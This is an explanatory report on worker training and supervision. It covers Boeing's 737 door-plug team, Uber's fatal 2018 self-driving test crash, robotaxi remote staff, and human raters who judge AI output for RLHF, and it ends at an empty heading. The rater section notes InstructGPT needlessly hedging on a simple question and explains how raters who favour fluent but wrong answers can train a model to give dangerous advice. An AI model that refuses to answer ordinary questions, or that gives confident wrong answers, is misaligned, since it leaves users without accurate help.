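The team had 24 members and one manager, and looked after every type of door and hatch on the 737. Its most experienced member had worked on 737 doors for about 25 years and believed he was the only person proficient in all of them. He had used a technical document to teach himself to open plugs, and had shown one or possibly two colleagues how. When most of the others worked on a plug, they only checked from the outside that it fitted properly.

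Boeing had no training records, so it had no list of people who could open a plug. A team lead on duty on 18 September told investigators that the door manager had asked him to open a "mid door", which he took to mean an ordinary door with a handle. When the manager said it was probably a plug, the team lead replied that a plug needed special tools. He did not have them, was unsure which ones he would need, and had never opened a plug. The manager later stated that he could not remember asking anyone to open the plug. If Boeing had kept a record of sign-offs, the manager could have seen before he asked that nobody on the shift was qualified.

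The NTSB accepts on-the-job training as a method. It lets people learn under real working conditions, and it is cheap because they contribute to production while they learn. Its weaknesses are that trainees learn different things from different trainers, that trainers can pass on bad habits, and that a learner's mistakes may go into the product. Progress is also harder to measure than in a classroom. The board set out three criteria for a sound programme:

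- Trainers and trainees know all the tasks that a worker must master to be fully qualified.
- A grading structure allows them to track the trainee's progress.
- The employer documents the results.

Boeing's training of the door team met none of these criteria, which require far less than the nuclear industry's systems approach to training. A factory could satisfy the first and third using a table with 24 names down the side, the team's tasks across the top, and a date and an assessor's initials in each completed square. An almost empty column under "open a door plug" would have shown Boeing long before September 2023 that it depended on one man for that task.

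### Practising a task that rarely comes up

Opening a door plug is difficult to teach on the job because the job seldom requires it. Fuselages arrive at Renton with the plugs already fitted, and workers open one only to deal with a problem. From the start of 2022 until the accident aircraft entered production in September 2023, staff filed removal records for plugs on six aircraft. For a team of 24, that is one chance to practise for every four workers over about 20 months. If the factory built 30 aircraft a month, the minimum the NTSB gives, it built roughly 600 in that time, and about one in a hundred needed a plug opened.

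The true number of openings was probably somewhat higher. Since 2018 the factory had filed 24 such records for 15 aircraft, because some aircraft needed the work more than once. At the same ratio, six aircraft would mean about ten openings. The records also omit undocumented openings, including the one that led to the accident. Even so, managers usually gave the task to the man who already knew how to do it. This made sense on any given day, but over the years it left his colleagues with almost no practice. He was on leave on 18 and 19 September.

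One remedy is to use each rare job to train other staff. If two trainees had joined the expert for each of the six aircraft, half of the team would have taken part once. But taking part once, perhaps a year before having to do the task alone, is weak preparation. An employer can also set up artificial practice, as nuclear plants do with simulators. Boeing could have let workers open and close a plug in a spare section of fuselage as often as they liked.

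A third option is to reserve the task for the few people who can do it and wait for them. A Boeing supervisor tried this on Sunday 17 September, when she found that nobody who could open a plug was available and decided to leave the work until the door team came in during the week. The team returned on Monday without its expert. Boeing's rule authorised the whole team to open plugs, although almost none of its members knew how. A rule that named qualified individuals would have delayed the repair by at least two more days, when the aircraft had already waited 17 days.

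The pilots of flight 1282 also faced something most people in their job never encounter, but airlines make pilots rehearse a sudden loss of cabin pressure. Both pilots put on their oxygen masks at once and completed the first two steps of the emergency procedure from memory, which was fortunate because the air had blown the checklist card out of its holder. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy reported in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the In-Flight Separation* that every crew member investigators interviewed had credited their training.

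The same two pilots had trouble with a step they had not rehearsed. When they took off their masks, the noise in their headsets was so loud that they could not hear each other or the air traffic controller. On the 737 MAX, a pilot has to close the mask's storage box and press a switch before the headset microphone works again. Alaska Airlines had explained this on a slide in a computer course. Its practice equipment had masks but no headset connections, and three simulator instructors who helped with the investigation had not known about the switch or taught it. The pilots put their masks back on and landed safely. They had carried out the steps they had practised but missed one they had only read about, although two pilots are a tiny sample.

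In 2024 Boeing introduced a written requirement that new members of the door team watch someone else do each task on a list, do it with help, and then do it ten times under supervision. This should work well for jobs that come up every day, but not for opening door plugs. A team of 24 would need 240 supervised openings, which would take 67 years if each of the six aircraft provided one opening, or 40 years if there were really ten. Boeing must therefore either have its staff open plugs for practice or leave this task off the list. The NTSB did not specify which Boeing had done.

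### An instruction of more than 50 pages

Whoever opened the plug also had to know that the job required a removal record. The rule was in an instruction called "Perform Part or Assembly Removal", which ran to more than 50 pages. It linked to several other instructions and listed more cases in which staff did not need a record than cases in which they did. Boeing's executives found it unwieldy. One of them said it had become so complicated because the company tried to clarify it or add something whenever staff failed to follow it. Boeing substantially revised the instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023.

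The additions did not fix the problem. Between 2018 and 2023 Boeing and the FAA dealt with 16 breaches of regulations that involved the instruction. Between 2020 and 2023 Boeing also sent its staff 12 alerts about removing parts. One of them, a reminder about the paperwork, went out on 24 July 2023, eight weeks before somebody opened the plug. In June 2023 the company began a formal review of the risks, which was unfinished at the time of the accident. The FAA had known about the problem for years, but its inspectors did not cite the instruction in any of the 68 alleged violations they recorded at Renton in the year to September 2023.

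Boeing updated its course on removals in 2020, and all 737 manufacturing and quality staff completed it when it was assigned to them that year and again in 2022. Removals still went wrong, which suggests a fault in the written instruction itself. The NTSB reasoned that people tend to choose the option that takes the least effort, so a worker who is confused by the instruction's exceptions may wrongly decide that no record is necessary. If so, shortening the instruction would help more than retraining staff on it.

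### What the investigators could not establish

Nobody has established who opened the plug or who closed it. All 24 members of the door team, their manager and some others gave statements, and the NTSB interviewed 17 people from the production line. None admitted to knowing. Boeing keeps its security video for only 30 days, so the September recordings were gone by January.

The board therefore acknowledged that it could not determine whether the people involved had enough training to understand why the removal record mattered. It found only that Boeing's training methods "decreased the likelihood" that door staff would open a plug correctly and file the record. The statement of probable cause sounds firmer, but it describes what Boeing failed to provide for its workforce in general, which the board could establish without identifying the people involved.

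Some of the evidence suggests that the removal record wasn't missing because of ignorance of the rule. All five members of the door team whom the NTSB interviewed had written removal records before. The least experienced had done so only "once or twice", but he understood that removing hardware generally required a record. The person who opened the plug may have known the rule and skipped it in a hurry, or may have assumed that a colleague had already filed the record. But that person may also have come from outside the team and been unfamiliar with both the rule and the plug.

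A search of Boeing's records in January 2024 found 62 earlier occasions since 2018 when staff had opened or removed a door plug, all with the correct paperwork. The search could find only documented cases, so it cannot show how often staff did this work without recording it.

Closing the plug without its bolts was a separate mistake. Better training for the door team might not have prevented it, because no one from the team was on duty that evening. The NTSB concluded that none of the people on duty would have known how to close and secure a plug, because that was not part of their jobs. To avoid the mistake, they needed only to know that they should leave the plug alone, or to be able to see at a glance that its bolts were missing.

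Accounts differ on how much pressure staff were under. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that factory workers had told investigators they felt pressured to work too fast and had been asked to do jobs they were not qualified for. According to the NTSB's final report, none of the production staff interviewed said they had ever been pressured into work beyond their capabilities, and most did not consider deadline pressure excessive. The NTSB warned that it had interviewed only a small part of the workforce. It had prepared a survey of Boeing's safety culture for October 2024, but postponed it when the machinists went on strike and then abandoned it because the answers would no longer have reflected conditions in September 2023. The NTSB made no finding on whether harmful pressure existed.

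The investigators also did not measure how much the loss of experienced staff contributed. They listed it as one of several failures, along with the instruction, the training and the missed inspection. Board member Michael Graham doubted that Boeing's systems at the time could have caught errors of this kind even with the right paperwork. The evidence best supports a narrower criticism of the training, that Boeing did not know which workers could open a door plug and so could not make sure that one of them did it.

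### Training, software and the production cap since the accident

The NTSB made three recommendations to Boeing about training, which it has no power to enforce. The first was that Boeing should set up a structured on-the-job training programme that defines the tasks a worker must master to be fully qualified and grades trainees on them. The second was that it should keep the results for later analysis, and the third was that it should give manufacturing staff recurrent training on when to write a removal record.

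Boeing's rule about ten supervised repetitions only partly meets the NTSB's recommendations. As the NTSB describes it, the rule applies to newly hired members of the 737 door team, while the recommendations cover manufacturing staff in general. It would not cover someone who joined the team in 2022 and has still never opened a plug. It is unclear whether Boeing had satisfied the board on any of the three recommendations by late 2026. Boeing's web page *Strengthening Safety & Quality* lists new training in safety management and safety culture for recruits in manufacturing and quality, but this general training does not qualify anyone for a particular task. More relevantly, Boeing now tracks the share of its workers who are proficient, as one of six measures of production health that it refined with the FAA.

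By June 2025 Boeing had also changed its production records software so that only staff with extra training on removals can start a removal record. Little information has emerged since then about how well this works. A busy manager cannot easily ignore this qualification rule, and it should reduce the number of faulty records. But a worker with the right tools can still open a plug without filing a record, as happened in 2023. The rule might even encourage this when an untrained worker wants to file a record and no trained colleague is available.

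A change to the plug itself may do more. Boeing and Spirit have designed two extra catches that hold the plug even without its bolts, and workers cannot fit the wall panels until the catches are engaged. Removed bolts will hang on short cords, so anyone passing can see that they are not in place. Like a better valve gauge in a nuclear plant, these changes help whoever is on duty, including people who should not be touching the plug. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start fitting the new parts to new aircraft in 2026, if the FAA certified them.

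The FAA responded to the accident by capping 737 MAX production at 38 a month, and in October 2025 it allowed Boeing to make 42. News reports disagree about whether a cap remained after that. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that the agency lifted the cap, whereas Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that it raised the cap to 42. In May 2026, the Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* still described production as capped at 42. That month Boeing passed another FAA review, which cleared the way for 47 a month.

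A cap on output slows the growth that makes qualified staff scarce, although it does not train anyone. The increases from 38 to 42 aircraft a month and then to 47 were 11% and 12%, whereas Boeing had more than tripled its output in the recovery before the accident. Chief executive Kelly Ortberg plans further increases of five aircraft a month, about six months apart, which gives the factory some time between them to bring recruits up to standard.

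Boeing's own capacity has since become the tighter limit. In September 2026 Airways reported that the company could not build wings fast enough to keep output steady at 47 aircraft a month. On 27 October, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*, Ortberg postponed a stable rate of 47 until 2027 and the move to 52 until the second half of that year. He also said that rework in final assembly had improved by 40% since the start of 2025. The figure is Boeing's own, and some of the improvement could come from better supplier parts rather than better-trained staff.

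Stephanie Pope, who runs Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told reporters in July 2026 that the company now uses a safety risk assessment to decide when it is ready for the next production rate (Khaleej Times, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, 2026). This is closer to what the NTSB thought Boeing should have done in 2022, provided the assessment covers staff experience as well as parts supply. To reach 52 aircraft a month, Boeing needs a fourth production line, in Everett, Washington, which was still awaiting certification in October. The new line will compete with Renton for workers who already know the job.

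## Uber's test drivers and the fatal crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety operator had passed all her training, according to Uber's training records, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

The main account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (HAR-19/03, 2019). The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and her knowledge of the self-driving system as factors, so the case is mostly about what an employer has to do after a worker has qualified.

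The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own self-driving system. At 9:58 p.m. it was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, driving itself at about 45 mph, when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died at the scene.

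### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Uber's operators had to watch the road and the software, with hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. They also recorded unusual events on a tablet. The software depended on them in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than its design allowed, it did nothing for one second, so that false alarms could clear and the operator could take control. If a crash was by then unavoidable, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, but did not brake hard to soften the impact.

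In Tempe, the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so it alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. Earlier on the same trip, she had taken control three seconds after the software warned her that it was disengaging, but her job was to notice failures that came without a warning.

Watching the road for hours while software drives is hard. Ordinary driving forces people to pay attention, because a car soon drifts out of its lane if they stop steering. A safety operator who looks away while the software is driving well suffers no consequences, and the next glance away seems a little safer. Psychologists call the resulting decline in watchfulness automation complacency. The NTSB cites research that found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aircraft accidents. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so an operator may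 do the job worse as the software improves.

Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode. Workers in the Ontario injury studies became safer with time in the job, but experience of monitoring a machine can make people less safe, because most of the time they see nothing go wrong.

Investigators timed the operator's glances from a video of the cabin. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent nearly 11 of them (34%) looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car at the 45 mph limit covers a third of a mile. It happened on the same stretch of road where the car crashed a lap later. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see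 the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

The operator told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet. The tablet's data showed no input from her at the time.

### Three weeks of training and a rule about phones

Uber considered applicants aged 21 or over with at least one to three years' driving experience, depending on their age. They could have no more than three minor traffic violations and no major ones in the previous three years, and no serious ones, such as drink-driving, in the previous seven. They also had an interview, a criminal background check and a written test of driving knowledge, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a supporting document from the investigation.

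Uber's test drivers trained for at least three weeks. They spent three days of the first week in a classroom learning company policies, and two days getting used to the car. In the second week they practised on a closed course, where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, including some who crossed the road in the wrong place. They learned the software's limitations and had to pass a written test and a driving test. In the third week they drove on public roads with a mentor, who either gave final approval or asked for more training.

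Uber's training was much better than the unstructured on-the-job training of Boeing's door team. Uber taught a set curriculum, tested trainees on it and required someone to approve each one. It also made trainees practise for the hazard that the operator later missed. However, an exercise on a closed course is short, the trainee expects something to happen, and an instructor is watching. Passing it shows that a trainee can spot a pedestrian and brake, but it is weak evidence that she will still be looking at the road after 152 hours in self-driving mode, the operator's total by the night of the crash.

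Uber's written phone policy stated that "no driver shall use a hand-held mobile device while driving a test vehicle". Operators could use a mounted, hands-free device for work such as navigation, but they could not text or dial even while stopped at a junction. A poster near the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated the ban. Instructors covered the policy in the first week of training, and the operator signed a general promise to follow the company's driver policies. Uber had no record that she had signed or received the phone policy itself.

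A separate signature would have given Uber better evidence that the test driver knew the rule against phone use. It probably would not have changed what she did, since she had put the phone in place about 15 minutes before setting off, and NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that she knew phone use was prohibited.

### One operator instead of two

The Advanced Technologies Group started in 2015 with 40 employees and had more than 1,000 by the time of the crash, so it nearly tripled each year on average. At that rate, about two-thirds of staff have less than a year's service at the end of each year, even if nobody leaves. The Tempe site alone had 254 operators, 16 supervisors and 40 test cars.

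Uber's self-driving group had no safety manager for its road tests and no formal safety plan. The head of operations had to act as safety manager as well, without experience in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for keeping the cars on the road and for deciding whether it was safe for them to be there.

When the operator joined in June 2017, each car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other used a laptop to record what the software did. In September and October 2017 Uber merged the two jobs. It had installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and it told investigators that using one operator per car let it increase the number of test cars. The same workforce could now run up to twice as many cars. The operator switched to the new role on 25 October. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise,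 used two people per car.

The tablet made recording easier, but the driver now had to look away from the road to use it. There was also no longer a colleague in the passenger seat, who might have seen the pedestrian and would probably have discouraged the driver from streaming a television show.

Without a colleague in the car, Uber could see what an operator was doing only by watching video from a camera facing the operator. Uber said that managers spot-checked the recordings at random, but it could not document how often. It acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone had broken a rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

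Each supervisor in Tempe had about 16 operators and could have watched five minutes of video from each of them every week in about 80 minutes. On the night of the crash, the operator looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the impact, so even a short sample of that trip would have revealed the problem. Nobody knows whether she had behaved the same way on earlier trips.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators who had broken its phone policy. It gave nine remedial training and dismissed the other nine, although its disciplinary policy called for dismissal in every case. Supervisors seldom checked unless someone had complained, so the true number of offenders was probably higher. With 18 cases in under a year, Uber should have asked whether the job itself was making people reach for their phones.

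Uber gave the operator a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. It based the bonus on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured whether she watched the road.

### How much of the blame belongs to the operator

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the self-driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed five contributing factors:

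- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- its ineffective oversight of operators
- its lack of adequate ways to deal with automation complacency
- the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of self-driving tests

The board attributed the three failures at Uber to an inadequate safety culture.

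There is a serious case for holding the operator responsible. She knew the rule, broke it for the whole trip, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity if she had been watching the road. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She also put her phone where she could see it before setting off, which is different from losing concentration during a dull shift. The NTSB called her 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate distraction, but also described her behaviour as a typical effect of complacency. Both may be true if dozens of uneventful laps had persuaded her that watching television was safe.

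Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking might have stopped the car despite the driver's behaviour, but Uber had switched them off during self-driving tests because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, also showed the car either stopping in time or slowing significantly.

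The board's findings are inconsistent with blaming the operator alone. Uber had removed the automatic braking and the second operator, and it rarely checked whether the remaining operator was paying attention. If Uber had dismissed her a week earlier, her replacement would have had the same dull job in a car with the same weaknesses.

Some critics think the NTSB was still too hard on the operator. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, a commentary on the investigation, objects that the board called a loss of vigilance all but inevitable, yet named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. He also argues that the term "complacency" places the fault in a person's head. His criticism of the ranking has some force, though the board's job is to explain accidents, not to assign legal blame. In the door plug case, the board named Boeing's failures as the probable cause. One possible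 reason is that it had video and phone records of an identified person in Tempe, whereas nobody knows who closed the plug at Boeing.

Lack of training explains little of the crash. The operator had learned the software's limitations, practised for jaywalkers and driven the route many times. A lesson on complacency might have helped, and the NTSB criticised Uber for failing to recognise that risk. But the board described people as very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and explaining this limitation to them does not remove it. The larger gap was supervision after training. Uber needed to review the in-car video, act on what it showed, and keep a second person in the car until there was good evidence that one was enough.

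### The changes Uber made

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and closed the Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed road tests in December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, now called mission specialists. Volvo's automatic braking stayed on, and Uber's software no longer suppressed braking in an emergency.

The new training again lasted at least three weeks and included 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before a specialist could operate a test car. It covered distraction, fatigue, emergency manoeuvres and how the two people in a car should communicate. Specialists had to pass written and driving tests and requalify every year. Experienced operators who moved to the new role needed at least 30 hours of additional training.

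Uber also changed the monitoring and work rules that applied after training. A new camera detected when the driver had looked away for several seconds, sounded a chime, and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. Before the crash, operators could drive for up to ten hours, with a break required after four and a half. Specialists now signed the phone policy separately, and any employee could ask for tests to stop over a safety concern.

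Uber also moved its training team from operations to a new safety department, so the people who decided whether an operator was ready no longer worked for those who needed cars on the road. The Department of Energy's certification step for nuclear staff serves a similar purpose.

The NTSB judged that these measures began to address the problems. Nobody has shown how well they would have worked in a large fleet. Two-person crews driving slowly around a one-mile loop are much easier to supervise than 254 operators in city traffic. Uber expected to take four or five years to put its full safety management system in place, but sold the self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, before then.

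### Written standards for test drivers

Written guidance on test drivers existed before the crash. In March 2015, SAE International, which sets technical standards for the car industry, published the first version of its J3018 guidelines, which included some advice on training and overseeing test drivers. The guidelines were voluntary, and Arizona set no requirements of its own for tests with a person in the car.

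More detailed guidance came out in November 2019, the month the NTSB finished its investigation. It came from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, or AVSC, an industry group whose members develop self-driving vehicles. AVSC (2019) divides the process into five stages: selection, basic driver training, training on the self-driving system, first drives on public roads, and periodic re-evaluation. Its main requirements at the selection stage are:

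- three years' driving experience and no serious moving violations in the past three years
- a driving assessment, a drug test and a criminal background check
- interviews and questionnaires to find people who expect the technology to fail

The AVSC warns against test drivers who are naively confident in the product, which is unusual because employers often look for enthusiasm. It adds that repeated success in tests does not reduce the need for vigilance.

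After basic training, drivers must pass a written exam and demonstrate their skills to an experienced instructor before they learn to operate the self-driving system. They then study what each sensor does well and badly, how to tell whether the system is engaged, and where it is likely to fail. The AVSC recommends that at least two people ride in the car during early tests, that they divide the work clearly, and that either be free to raise a concern.

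Uber's programme in 2017 already met several of the AVSC's requirements, and its check for serious driving offences went back seven years instead of three. Adopting the AVSC's rules on selection and basic training would probably have changed little in Tempe. Its recommendation to have two people in the vehicle would have mattered more, if Uber had accepted that its tests were still at an early stage.

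SAE incorporated the AVSC's guidance into J3018 in December 2020 and upgraded it from an information report to a recommended practice. According to SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), novice testers should work alongside experienced ones, and managers should explain any update that affects how a car behaves. Staff should adjust the software during a road test only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable.

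Both documents are voluntary. A company can ask an outside body to check whether it follows its own procedures, and the AVSC reported in 2021 that the certification firm TÜV SÜD had audited how the developer Argo AI selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. Uber and Waymo joined the consortium in February 2023.

### Monitors and remote staff in robotaxi fleets

These standards cover someone in the car who can brake, accelerate, steer and change gear. Robotaxi companies have since moved people out of the driver's seat. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. When it is unclear how a car should proceed, its software can send a question to a remote assistant. Waymo says the assistant gives advice while the software continues to control the car. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor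 in the front passenger seat.

A monitor in the passenger seat has the same dull task as Uber's operators but cannot use the pedals as a driver would, so a driving test does not qualify someone for this job. An assessor would need to test how quickly the monitor notices a hazard and stops the car with the controls within reach.

Remote assistance requires other skills, such as understanding a street from camera images and answering quickly. However well trained, an assistant who waits for requests can help only when the software detects that it needs help, and in Tempe the software did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. The 2020 edition of J3018 left out the related job of remote driving, in which someone controls the car from elsewhere, because too little was known about it for even preliminary guidance.

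Fleet growth affects remote staff differently from operators in cars. Suppose one assistant serves 20 cars, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes two minutes. The assistant is busy for 20 minutes an hour. If the fleet grows to 60 cars before the company has qualified anyone else, the requests fill the whole hour, and cars wait whenever several ask at once. A company that reports only how many cars each assistant serves leaves out how often the cars need help and how long they wait.

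American states have regulated these jobs differently. California's 2018 rules for tests without a driver required companies to monitor the cars remotely, train their remote operators and certify that each had completed the training. For tests with an operator on board, the state required specialised training and a permit. In its 2018 guidance, Pennsylvania asked companies for a training plan and measures against fatigue and inattention. Above 25 mph, it also called for either a second person in the car or enhanced training for a single operator. Pennsylvania's permits were voluntary, but all six developers then testing in the state had applied, and officials asked each for more information before approving its application.

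When the NTSB finished its investigation in 2019, Arizona still did not require developers to apply before testing vehicles with an operator on board. The board recommended that the state require an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require safety assessments from developers and evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 had permits to test in California. In 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but these reports can reveal failures by staff or software only after a crash.

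The AVSC suggests that states with concerns about test drivers ask companies for a summary of their training. Uber could have supplied a respectable summary in early 2018. A regulator could have found the weakness in its programme only by also asking how often supervisors watched the cabin video and what they did about drivers they caught using their phones.

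## Raters and annotators hired to judge AI output

Raters judge, label or write AI output under written instructions. Employers also call them annotators, labellers or tutors, and many work for outside contractors rather than the company whose model they rate. A rater who marks a wrong answer as the better one hurts nobody at the time, but a developer may use that rating to train a model, which may then give similar wrong answers to many people.

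### How a rating reaches a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's preferences into a score that a computer can calculate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters first wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. Raters then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer in a pair a rater would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model on about 31,000 requests, with no human ratings at this stage.

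The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance.

The formula shows why some errors do more damage than others. If raters pick the worse answer one time in five through random slips, the better answer still wins 80% of comparisons and scores about 1.4 points higher, so training still pushes the model in the right direction. But if raters without medical knowledge are impressed by confident writing and choose a confident wrong answer about drug doses 80% of the time, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 points higher. Training then makes the model more likely to give similar answers, and collecting more ratings from the same people would not help.

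When a rater ranks several answers at once, one misjudgement can put several errors into the data. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, and a rater who puts the worst answer first gets eight of them wrong. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons.

When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. OpenAI's researchers suspected that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the raters did roughly what OpenAI had asked and the problem was the instruction.

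Developers also use raters to test finished models. OpenAI's raters recorded whether each answer made up facts, gave harmful advice or encouraged violence, among other things. Early in the project, OpenAI also asked them whether an answer was "potentially harmful". This required too much speculation about how people would use the answer, so OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content. If the same people supply the training data and judge the final model, any problem they all tend to overlook can get into the model and go unnoticed in testing.

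### OpenAI's screening test

OpenAI wanted raters who would notice offensive or upsetting material, so it gave candidates four tasks:

- flag sensitive content in a set of requests and answers that the researchers had already labelled
- rank several answers to the same request, for comparison with the researchers' rankings
- write replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7
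- name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech

The approximate cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. OpenAI used its judgement to make the final choice and hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI.

OpenAI's screening test was close to task-specific qualification, since most of it consisted of samples of the real work and the researchers who graded it knew what they wanted. The self-assessment was the weakest part, because people who do not recognise an insult cannot know that they are missing it. Passing showed good judgement about sensitive writing, but the test was too broad to show whether a candidate could check a drug dose or a legal argument, so OpenAI generally told raters to skip work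 that needed expertise they did not have.

After hiring the raters, OpenAI trained them, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It kept the team small partly to make this communication easier. It also changed the instructions during the project, sometimes because they were confusing. Ouyang and colleagues do not mention retesting the raters after these changes.

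The results do not show that screening made raters more consistent. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). OpenAI also recruited a group from the same suppliers without a screening test, to check whether people who had not helped to train the model also liked its output. These unscreened raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), and preferred InstructGPT to the older model about as often as the screened raters did.

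The screening may still have been useful. OpenAI selected people for agreement with its researchers and for sensitivity to harmful content, not for agreement with one another. People who notice subtler problems may even disagree more often about how serious they are. To find out whether screening worked, OpenAI would have had to give screened and unscreened raters the same sensitive answers and compare how many problems each group caught.

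Anthropic took a different approach in the same year. Its researchers let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not select them by agreement, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned a few who produced very poor data. This approach makes sense for learning what people like, but much less sense for judging drug doses, where a rater who disagrees with the correct answer has made a mistake.

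### Agreement and competence

Agreement is the easiest measure of rating quality because nobody needs to know the right answer. The raw percentage can mislead, though. Suppose two raters each judge whether the same 100 chatbot answers are safe:

| | Second rater says safe | Second rater says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater says safe** | 82 | 8 |
| **First rater says unsafe** | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But each rater calls 90% of the answers safe, so even if they had marked answers at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

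(0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these raters hardly agree on which answers are unsafe. For a choice between two answers, where chance agreement is 50%, OpenAI's 72.6% agreement rate would give a kappa of about 0.45.

Even a high kappa shows only that raters are consistent. Two raters whose mistakes are unrelated will agree on about 73% of pairs whether each is right 84% of the time or wrong 84% of the time.

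Raters' mistakes are often related because the same things mislead them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on training methods, lists a preference for fluent wrong answers, and for long ones, among the common errors in rating data. In a set of 100 pairs of answers about medicines, the more fluent answer might be correct in 80 pairs and give a dangerous dose in the other 20. Two raters who always chose the fluent answer would agree with each other on all 100 pairs. A pharmacist would agree with each of them on 80, enough to clear a 75% cut-off like OpenAI's, although they got every dangerous pair wrong. A better test would score the dangerous pairs separately and fail anyone who missed them.

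Employers can detect mistakes that raters share by comparing their judgments with those of experts. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) distinguishes agreement among raters, which measures consistency, from agreement with experts, which developers use to decide whom to keep. For example, in *HPSv3* (2025), a study of preferences between AI-generated images, twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs. Each would-be rater then had to match the artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random.

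Twenty questions are enough to exclude people who guess, since a guesser would pass less than 1% of the time. They less reliably separate adequate raters from mediocre ones. Someone who would match the artists on 70% of all pairs has about a 24% chance of passing, and someone who would match them on 80% has about a 37% chance of failing. A longer test would reduce these errors but would take raters more time and require the experts to label more pairs.

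A test at entry also cannot show whether a rater keeps to the standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits because raters' labels drift over time. According to a review in *Users as Annotators* (2025), employers can mix questions with known answers into ordinary work and retrain raters whose results fall below a threshold. This is a cheap way to requalify raters and, unlike a one-off examination, it tests them when they do not know they are being watched. It works only for questions with an established right answer, which many questions of preference do not have.

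### xAI's overnight tests

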